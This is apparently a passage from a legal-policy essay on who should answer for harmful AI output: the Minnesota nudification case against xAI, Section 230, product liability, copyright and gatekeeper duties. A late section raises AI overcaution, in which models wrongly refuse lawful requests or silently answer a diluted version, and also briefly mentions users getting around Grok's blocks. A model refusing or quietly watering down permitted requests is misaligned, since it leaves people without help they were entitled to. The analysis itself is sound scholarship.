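The state answered the objection about consent by saying that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That works for nude photographs but less well for Tewson's bikini picture, since she would have to buy the bikini to get a picture that harms nobody. The state's two answers on satire fit poorly together. It argued that parody is exempt because a reasonable viewer would not believe it, but also that a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman is acceptable as long as nobody uses an automatic tool to make it. The second answer suggests that Grok could not lawfully draw a realistic one.

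The state's strongest point was that the existing laws xAI proposed relying on, such as the Take It Down Act, apply after someone has made an image. The office compared this to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak. Someone first has to find the image, and more than half of victims don't know who made it, according to testimony before the legislature. Takedown laws also don't address images that the maker never posts, which may still harm the woman depicted, as the witnesses described.

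xAI cited its 2026 enforcement figures of 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC and 244 arrests as proof that it polices misuse, while the state cited them as proof of how much misuse there is. The figures can't settle the dispute, because such numbers rise both when more people abuse a service and when the company searches for abuse more thoroughly.

### Why the courts refused, then paused the law

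Donovan Frank, the federal judge in the case, refused three times to block the law but did not decide whether it was constitutional. In Frank (2026), his *Order* of 31 July, he rejected an emergency request because xAI had filed it nearly three months after the governor signed the bill and only three days before the law took effect. The delay suggested to him that the harm was not immediate.

On 4 September the judge refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law until the end of the case. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he left the First Amendment question open. Miller's *xAI loses bid to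 freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026) reports that on 9 September he also refused to suspend the law while xAI appealed.

Masnick thought the judge had made too much of the delay, because three months is an ordinary time to prepare a challenge to a new law. The state replied, with good reason, that opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, due to take effect on the same day, had sued within weeks and had their arguments ready for a ruling before 1 August. But delay has no bearing on whether a law restricts too much speech. In February 2026 the regional appeals court had also relied on delay when it left Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes in force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). However, that challenger had waited 16 months, while xAI waited less than three.

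On 2 October the same appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, put Minnesota's nudification law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The order is a setback for the state, but it doesn't show whether the judges thought the law overbroad.

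The law had a measurable effect in its two months in force. Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI had disabled nudification for users in the state and that Grok's moderation of image-editing prompts there rose by more than 10%. That figure doesn't separate abusive requests from lawful ones, but the changes show that a company running a hosted model can apply one state's rules to that state's users, and that xAI had been allowing some edits it could have blocked.

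### Suits over Grok and the British offences

Victims have also sued without waiting for new laws. The Minnesota memorandum lists a class action in California by five children who allege that people used Grok to turn their photographs into CSAM, and suits by two Arkansas families over pictures of their daughters. A British member of Parliament who had criticised Musk sued over fake images showing her drugged and prepared for assault. According to the memorandum, SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

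xAI has meanwhile sued users whom it accuses of getting around Grok's blocks to make sexual images. This follows Musk's position in January that the user is the author. The two kinds of suit are compatible, because a user can be at fault for asking and a company for making the request so easy to fulfil.

Britain has concentrated on criminal law. Its offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator for CSAM covers things made or adapted for that purpose, including electronic files. It can therefore cover a LoRA trained on abuse images, even though the file does nothing until the user adds it to a model. It does not cover a general model merely because somebody could misuse it. When the government announced the offence in February 2025, it set the maximum sentence at five years.

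The British offence resembles the part of the EU ban that concerns a system's purpose, but it places no general duty on other developers to install safeguards. This gives ordinary developers much more certainty, but the offence doesn't cover a careless company with a lawful product. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 separately makes it a crime to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. Home users, whom the EU ban leaves to national law, can be prosecuted in Britain under that Act.

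### Whether Section 230 covers AI output

In the United States, a developer sued by a victim may try to invoke Section 230, which Minnesota's law does not change. The defence depends on who created the picture, because Section 230 covers only content provided by someone else. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it.

In 2008 a federal appeals court applied that definition to Roommates.com, a housing site that required users to disclose details such as their sex and sexual orientation. The court held that a service loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. When a user asks Grok to undress a woman, the user supplies her photograph and the idea, but Grok generates the nude body, so the developer's contribution looks material. Grok adds content the user did not provide, which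 a word processor never does, and this weakens the developer's best defense, that its software responds neutrally to whatever the user types.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 does not protect content an AI composes. His remark does not bind any court, and courts decided the best-known early cases on other grounds. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary libel law, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.

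In the Minnesota case, the state argues against xAI's free-speech claim by saying that Grok only helps users create content. If that were right, Section 230 might protect xAI from lawsuits by the victims the state wants to help. xAI has a stronger free-speech claim if Grok's pictures are its own expression, but that would make it harder to claim Section 230 protection by describing them as someone else's information.

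### Defective products

Product liability law lets victims sue without settling the question of who is speaking. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it intended no harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

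In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as weak age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

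Minnesota cited her ruling to support its claim that Grok is a tool, but the ruling supports that claim only in part, because the judge was deciding whether a case could continue and she separated design from expression. Under that distinction, a victim could complain that xAI released an image editing tool without a check on undressing real people. A victim would have a harder case against a company that had good checks and missed one picture, since a product can fail occasionally without being defective. American product law and the EU's test of reasonable safeguards are similar on this point.

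### Copyright

Film studios have also asked courts to hold developers responsible for output that infringes copyright. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, whose image generator would draw their characters on request. The studios pointed out that Midjourney already blocked some violent and nude images and argued that it could block their characters too. Midjourney claimed fair use in its defence.

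The Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling of March 2026 makes it harder to hold Midjourney liable for its customers' infringement. The studios would have to prove intent, which is harder because an image generator, like the Betamax, has many lawful uses. But *Cox* concerned a company that carried other people's files. If Midjourney itself makes the copy when a user types a character's name, the studios can sue it as the infringer, and its intent matters much less.

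European courts reached different results on related questions in November 2025. In a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that this memorisation was a form of copying. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible when simple prompts produced the lyrics. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train them, because the model did not store those photographs.

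Both were first-instance rulings, and the facts differed because the Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce the songs. Whether weights can contain copies matters most for open-weight models. If they can, publishing the weights may infringe copyright with each download. If they can't, a developer that gives its model away is responsible for much less of what people make with it at home.

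## Should model developers hold this role?

Recent laws differ on who should prevent abusive images. The EU and Minnesota put duties on the company whose software makes the image, the Take It Down Act puts them on the website that shows it, and Britain mostly punishes the person who asks for it. Lawyers and philosophers are divided along similar lines, and some are more concerned about who does the checking than about gaps in it.

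### Stopping a picture before it exists

The case for developers is that they can see misuse before it causes harm. If a man asks a hosted model to undress a colleague in a photograph, the developer has his request, her photograph and his account before the image is made. A social network receives the image only after he posts it, and strangers may have saved it by the time she complains.

In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks a company such as OpenAI can probably enforce its own rules much more effectively than a social network can, because it produces the content and checks it before the user sees anything, whereas a social network has to judge whatever its users send. He adds that AI companies have an incentive to be careful, because nobody knows whether the laws that shield social networks from suits over users' posts also protect AI companies. Congress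 would weaken that incentive if it extended Section 230 to AI output.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) argues against such blanket immunity. It applies three areas of American law (defamation, speech integral to a crime, and wrongful death) to harmful answers like those testers had provoked from chatbots. One recurring question is who created the content, which a court might answer differently for a chatbot that quotes a web page than for one that composes a new accusation.

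In Germany, the question can involve criminal law, because generating, possessing and distributing CSAM are all crimes there. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) begins by imagining the arrests of a company's chief executive, a researcher who has published a model, and a start-up founder. It finds that a provider's liability for what users make may depend on its technical expertise, its moderation, and whether its product includes features for sharing the results. On that approach, an image generator attached to a public feed, as Grok was, carries more legal risk than the generator alone. The threat of prison would push companies to build safeguards, but it could also deter cautious researchers from publishing at all.

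Abiri shows that developers can enforce their rules, but they must also be willing to do so. xAI controlled the generator, the checks and the website, yet it let the pictures through for weeks. Even a willing developer can't determine consent or motive from a request.

Developers also can't stop people from going elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people ask hosted models to undress someone and the models refuse 950 of them. If 40% of those refused then use an open-weight tool, they make 380 fakes, which brings the total to 430 with the 50 that the hosted models produced. The refusals would then have prevented 57% of the fakes rather than 95%. The 40% is invented, and the true figure may be lower because convenience seems to matter a great deal, judging by the surge after Grok introduced one-click editing.

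### Judging what people publish

People who would leave the main check with hosts and distributors point out that a picture often becomes harmful only when someone publishes it in a particular way. A host can see the caption, the audience and the account's earlier posts, and it hears from the person shown. Checking at publication also leaves private drafts and jokes alone.

Fisher, Howard and Kira argued in 2024 that platforms don't need special rules for AI content. A faked recording of a politician can disrupt an election whether or not AI produced it, so platforms should apply the same policy either way. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, agrees, but compares what people could post until recently with what they can post now. Until recently, most people who thought Donald Trump served Chinese interests could only say so. Now they can post a convincing video of him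 kowtowing to Xi Jinping. Platforms had few policies on realistic fiction because there was little of it, and Brown isn't surprised that they are adding some, such as labels.

A check at publication does nothing about a fake that its maker keeps private. A woman who discovers that a colleague has a folder of fake nudes of her has reason to feel wronged even if nobody else has seen them. He has used her body, or a convincing version of it, for a purpose she never agreed to, and she can't be sure the files will stay on his computer. Few people want the police involved when someone imagines or sketches such a scene, but a realistic file can leak and be mistaken for a photograph. This argument is strong for sexual fakes and weaker for the picture of two colleagues kissing, which does most of its damage when it reaches an employer or a spouse. Many countries already punish possession of CSAM.

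American lawmakers face a separate obstacle in the First Amendment. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that current doctrine protects most AI-generated content, including political falsehoods and many intimate fakes, because exceptions such as obscenity and fighting words fit them poorly. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has also given growing weight to editorial autonomy. Once courts treat moderation as an editorial choice, a law that dictates it is presumptively unconstitutional. Mei regards this as a failure of the doctrine, which she fears has become a general veto on governing. If she is right, moving the duty from developers to hosts would not make it constitutional. Her conclusion is a prediction, and the judge in the Minnesota case left the question open.

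### Holding the user responsible

Locke wanted people to print freely and answer afterwards for anything unlawful. The same rule would make users answer for unlawful AI images, because they pick the victim, write the request and decide where the picture goes. Other people's requests would still go through.

AI companies' contracts already tend to leave any rights in a model's output with the user. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) compares several developers' terms and finds that the companies appear to pass any copyright in the output to the user, in some cases only if the user obeys the terms. Google claims no rights in what people generate with its open-weight model Gemma. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium makes the user the owner as far as the law permits. Owning a picture is different from being liable for it, but a company that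 has given up its rights in the output can more easily argue that the user is liable for it too.

Copyright law supports the argument in some cases. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) argues that the user is more likely to be liable when they upload a protected work and have a model alter it. A deployer that itself distributes copied output for profit is in the same position as a website offering the work.

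Holding users responsible is difficult because many victims of nudification don't know who made the images, and some of the makers are children with no money. In other cases the user did nothing wrong, as when someone asks a chatbot an honest question about a neighbour and receives an invented criminal record.

Locke's rule therefore works only if somebody keeps a record. The Act of 1662 required printers to put their names on books, and a hosted developer can do something similar by keeping account records and handing them over when a court orders it. The developer would then provide evidence without interfering with most requests. However, the company would also be storing what people ask, including requests they would not want anyone to read. When a model runs on a home computer, its developer has no such record.

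### Whose speech the output is

If users are to bear the blame for AI output, they may also deserve free-speech protection for it. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, accept that today's programs have no rights. They base protection mainly on users' rights to speak with a program's help and to hear what it produces. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating the model as a tool. A person who uses it to convey a message keeps the protection, even if the model distorts the message. But a noise, such as a tree falling, doesn't become speech just because someone hears it.

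In a 2025 article that Brown discusses, Fisher doubts that users control a model's output enough to be its sole authors, because a prompt leaves "many fine-grained decisions" to the model. She concludes that AI-generated content lacks the expressive value of human work, has a weaker claim to protection and should be labeled. She makes an exception when a user adopts the content, for example by pasting it into a post. The content then counts as the user's speech and gets its value from the user's autonomy.

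Brown thinks the exception may undo the rule. If people adopt a paragraph by pasting it, they should also adopt a deepfake by posting it, and most of the content Fisher wants labelled would become the poster's own speech. Nobody has said exactly what adoption requires. A defender of Fisher could answer that adoption comes in degrees. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's text has usually checked it and will have to defend it, whereas someone who posts the first of forty generated clips may not have watched it to the end. That is plausible, but it depends on what the poster knew, which a host can't see.

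This dispute affects where to put a check, because people can adopt a picture only after it exists. On Fisher's account, a host that deletes an adopted post interferes with someone's speech, while a model that declines a request has mostly withheld help. Developers would then have more freedom to refuse requests than hosts have to delete posts. On Volokh and colleagues' account, a law that forces the refusal already interferes with both speaking and listening. Their view seems better when a government orders the refusal, because a ban on chatbot answers that criticise the government would do harm before anyone could adopt those answers. Neither view protects a person who adopts a libel.

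Some philosophers also dispute whether a model could ever be the speaker. Garvey argued in 2022 that some AI deserves protection because people, too, often speak without reflecting. Brown replies that people can reflect on what they have said and take it back, and that there is reason to doubt AI systems can. Butlin and Viebahn hold that a language model can't even make an assertion because, like a broken thermometer, it isn't harmed by losing credibility. Users and developers can claim protection without relying on these arguments, which concern the model's own rights.

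### A few companies and the governments that lean on them

Others worry more about developers' power than about their failures. A few companies decide what their models will write or draw for about a billion people. If each person made one request a day and the models wrongly refused one in 10,000, they would refuse 100,000 lawful requests a day, and few outsiders would notice. When a host removes a post, the author knows, followers may ask where it went, and European law entitles the author to a reason and an appeal. A refused request leaves no post to restore, and if a model quietly answers a safer version of the question, the person may not know that anything is missing.

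Brown cites a 2024 review by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who found that AI companies' content policies went well beyond what international human rights standards justify and might be biased on subjects such as transgender athletes. They did not ask governments to step in. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri worries that Silicon Valley companies will apply American standards everywhere, whereas newspaper editors and public intellectuals used to enforce the standards of their own communities.

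Government pressure could make this worse. For example, on 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement, by a vote of 2–0, and invited comments until the end of the month. A presidential order in December 2025 had told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

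The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on the ordinary law against deceiving customers. It warns that a company may deceive them by steering a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to obey a state law such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The company may avoid this by truthfully stating the model's aims. According to passages quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, consumers expect AI systems to aim at true and accurate answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the agency distinguishes deliberate steering from accidental errors and wants disclosures to be prominent.

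The proposal rests on a reasonable idea. A company that advertises impartial answers and secretly tilts them misleads its customers, and the proposal would let it tilt them openly. But somebody has to decide which answers are accurate and which aims are ideological. EFF (2026) objected that the FTC would become the judge of accuracy, that its judgment would depend on viewpoint, and that it would work as a prior restraint. EFF also thought the disclaimers would make the problem worse and that the vague wording invited "jawboning", meaning informal official pressure on companies. The ACLU (2026), the American civil liberties group, pointed out that people use the same models for protected speech and for other things, which makes it hard to write a single rule for all uses.

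The International Center for Law & Economics also doubted the FTC's claim that its reading could override state laws. Companies can generally obey both, and courts are unlikely to defer much to agency guidance. But guidance can change behaviour without a court, as the Rhode Island commission's notices did. While the statement was still a proposal, Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggested that companies consider whether their public claims matched their models' aims and whether they had documented decisions about steering. This was sensible legal advice, but it also means that a developer training a chatbot to correct a political falsehood must now consider how federal officials will see the correction. Such pressure could reach further than the Rhode Island notices, which cleared particular titles from one state's shops, because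 one change to a hosted model can alter its answers everywhere.

Developers may have their own constitutional defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting moderation, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they decide which posts to show. Brown sees little difference between those choices and an AI company's decisions about what its chatbot won't produce. But he notes that conduct counts as expression in American law only if an audience would recognise a message in it. A user whose chatbot cuts off a sexual conversation may see no message there.

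None of these rights helps a person when the company itself refuses their request. The philosopher Rubén Marciel considers whether citizens' right to information could also require governments to act, for instance by making private media present controversial issues fairly. Applying such a rule to chatbots would need officials to make the kind of judgment that EFF opposes.

Competition could also limit developers' power. Abiri notes that political social networks such as Truth Social and Gab have struggled because a network needs many users to be useful, while a chatbot works equally well for ten people. Groups that dislike one company's rules can therefore run their own model. He has a low opinion of the likely result, which he illustrated with a customised ChatGPT that told him Trump had won the 2020 election. People who want abusive images can also move to another model, so competition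 limits developers' safeguards as well as their power. Developers could reduce the unfairness of refusals more directly by telling users which rule applied, offering a review and publishing false-refusal rates.

### Five gatekeepers and four kinds of content

Kraakman's test is whether direct penalties and private incentives fail, and whether the gatekeeper can reliably block the misconduct and detect it at reasonable cost. The results vary more by type of content than the general arguments imply. The table gives a judgment on whether the law should require each gatekeeper to act.

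| Gatekeeper | CSAM | Non-consensual intimate imagery | Copyright | False news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted developer | Yes; almost no request is lawful | Yes for nudity and sex; no where only motive or context matters | After notice about a particular work | No duty to block; ordinary liability for its own statements |
| Open-weight developer | Yes, before release | Limited duty before release | No; it can't recall copies | No; it can't correct copies |
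| Host | Yes; it can match known files cheaply | Yes, after a report | Yes, after notice | Only after a court finds a statement unlawful |
| App store | Yes, for apps that make or share it | Yes, with checks after approval | Only for apps promoted for copying | No |
| Payment company | Yes, against sellers | Only against businesses built on it | No; lawful sales would suffer | No |

Penalties for CSAM are severe, but many offenders are anonymous or abroad. Most large companies already look for it, so a duty to do so would mainly affect careless ones. Because almost nobody has a lawful reason to ask for such images, a hosted developer can refuse broadly with little effect on legitimate users. It still needs human review before it reports anyone, as Google's mistake about the father in San Francisco showed. An open-weight developer can remove abuse images from its training data and test the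 model, but it can't control the model after release. Hosts already have hash lists for known files. App stores don't see the pictures people make, but they can test an app and remove it. Payment companies see even less and can act only against material that someone sells.

Direct penalties often fail against intimate fakes too, and nudify apps earn money from the abuse. A hosted developer can detect nudity, so it can refuse to undress real people unless they have opted in. Requiring it to guess at motives as well would block many harmless pictures. Cleaning the training data makes an open-weight model worse at generating nudes, but a LoRA can restore the ability, so open-weight developers should have only a modest duty. Hosts usually learn from the victim that consent is missing, so their duty should begin with her report and extend to identical copies. App stores can require face-swapping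 apps to block nudes, as some already do, and check that the apps still do so after approval. Payment companies can act quickly, as they did with Civitai, but they tend to cut off lawful adult work too, so a legal duty for them makes sense only against businesses that exist to make or sell the fakes.

Copyright owners are better able to protect themselves. They can sue people who sell copies, and they earn money by licensing, so there is less reason to make others protect them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* suggests that a court could limit a generative service's duty to infringements it knows about. Future outputs are hard to police, but a developer that hosts its model could meet that duty for a named character or a famous photograph. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* adds that output filters reduce a deployer's liability partly because they show that its product isn't designed for infringement.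 *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* finds no simple equivalent of takedown for a model's weights, and sympathetic courts could extend the Betamax rule to publishing them. Hosts already work under a notice rule and have a particular file to examine. App stores and payment companies would have to punish a whole app or shop over disputed items, which is justified only where the business promotes copying, as Grokster did. Owners can already sue such a business, so a duty on payment companies would add little.

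False news mostly fails the test at the first step, because Kraakman wrote about misconduct and most false statements, apart from libel and fraud, are lawful. Hosts and developers can seldom judge a new claim, but a court's finding gives a host a firm basis for acting. App stores and payment companies are too far removed from individual statements to judge them, and the developer of a downloaded model can't update every copy to cover later events. But if a developer hosts its own model and the chatbot invents a crime in reply to an honest question, the developer is the nearest thing to an author, and courts can use ordinary libel law to decide whether it was careless.
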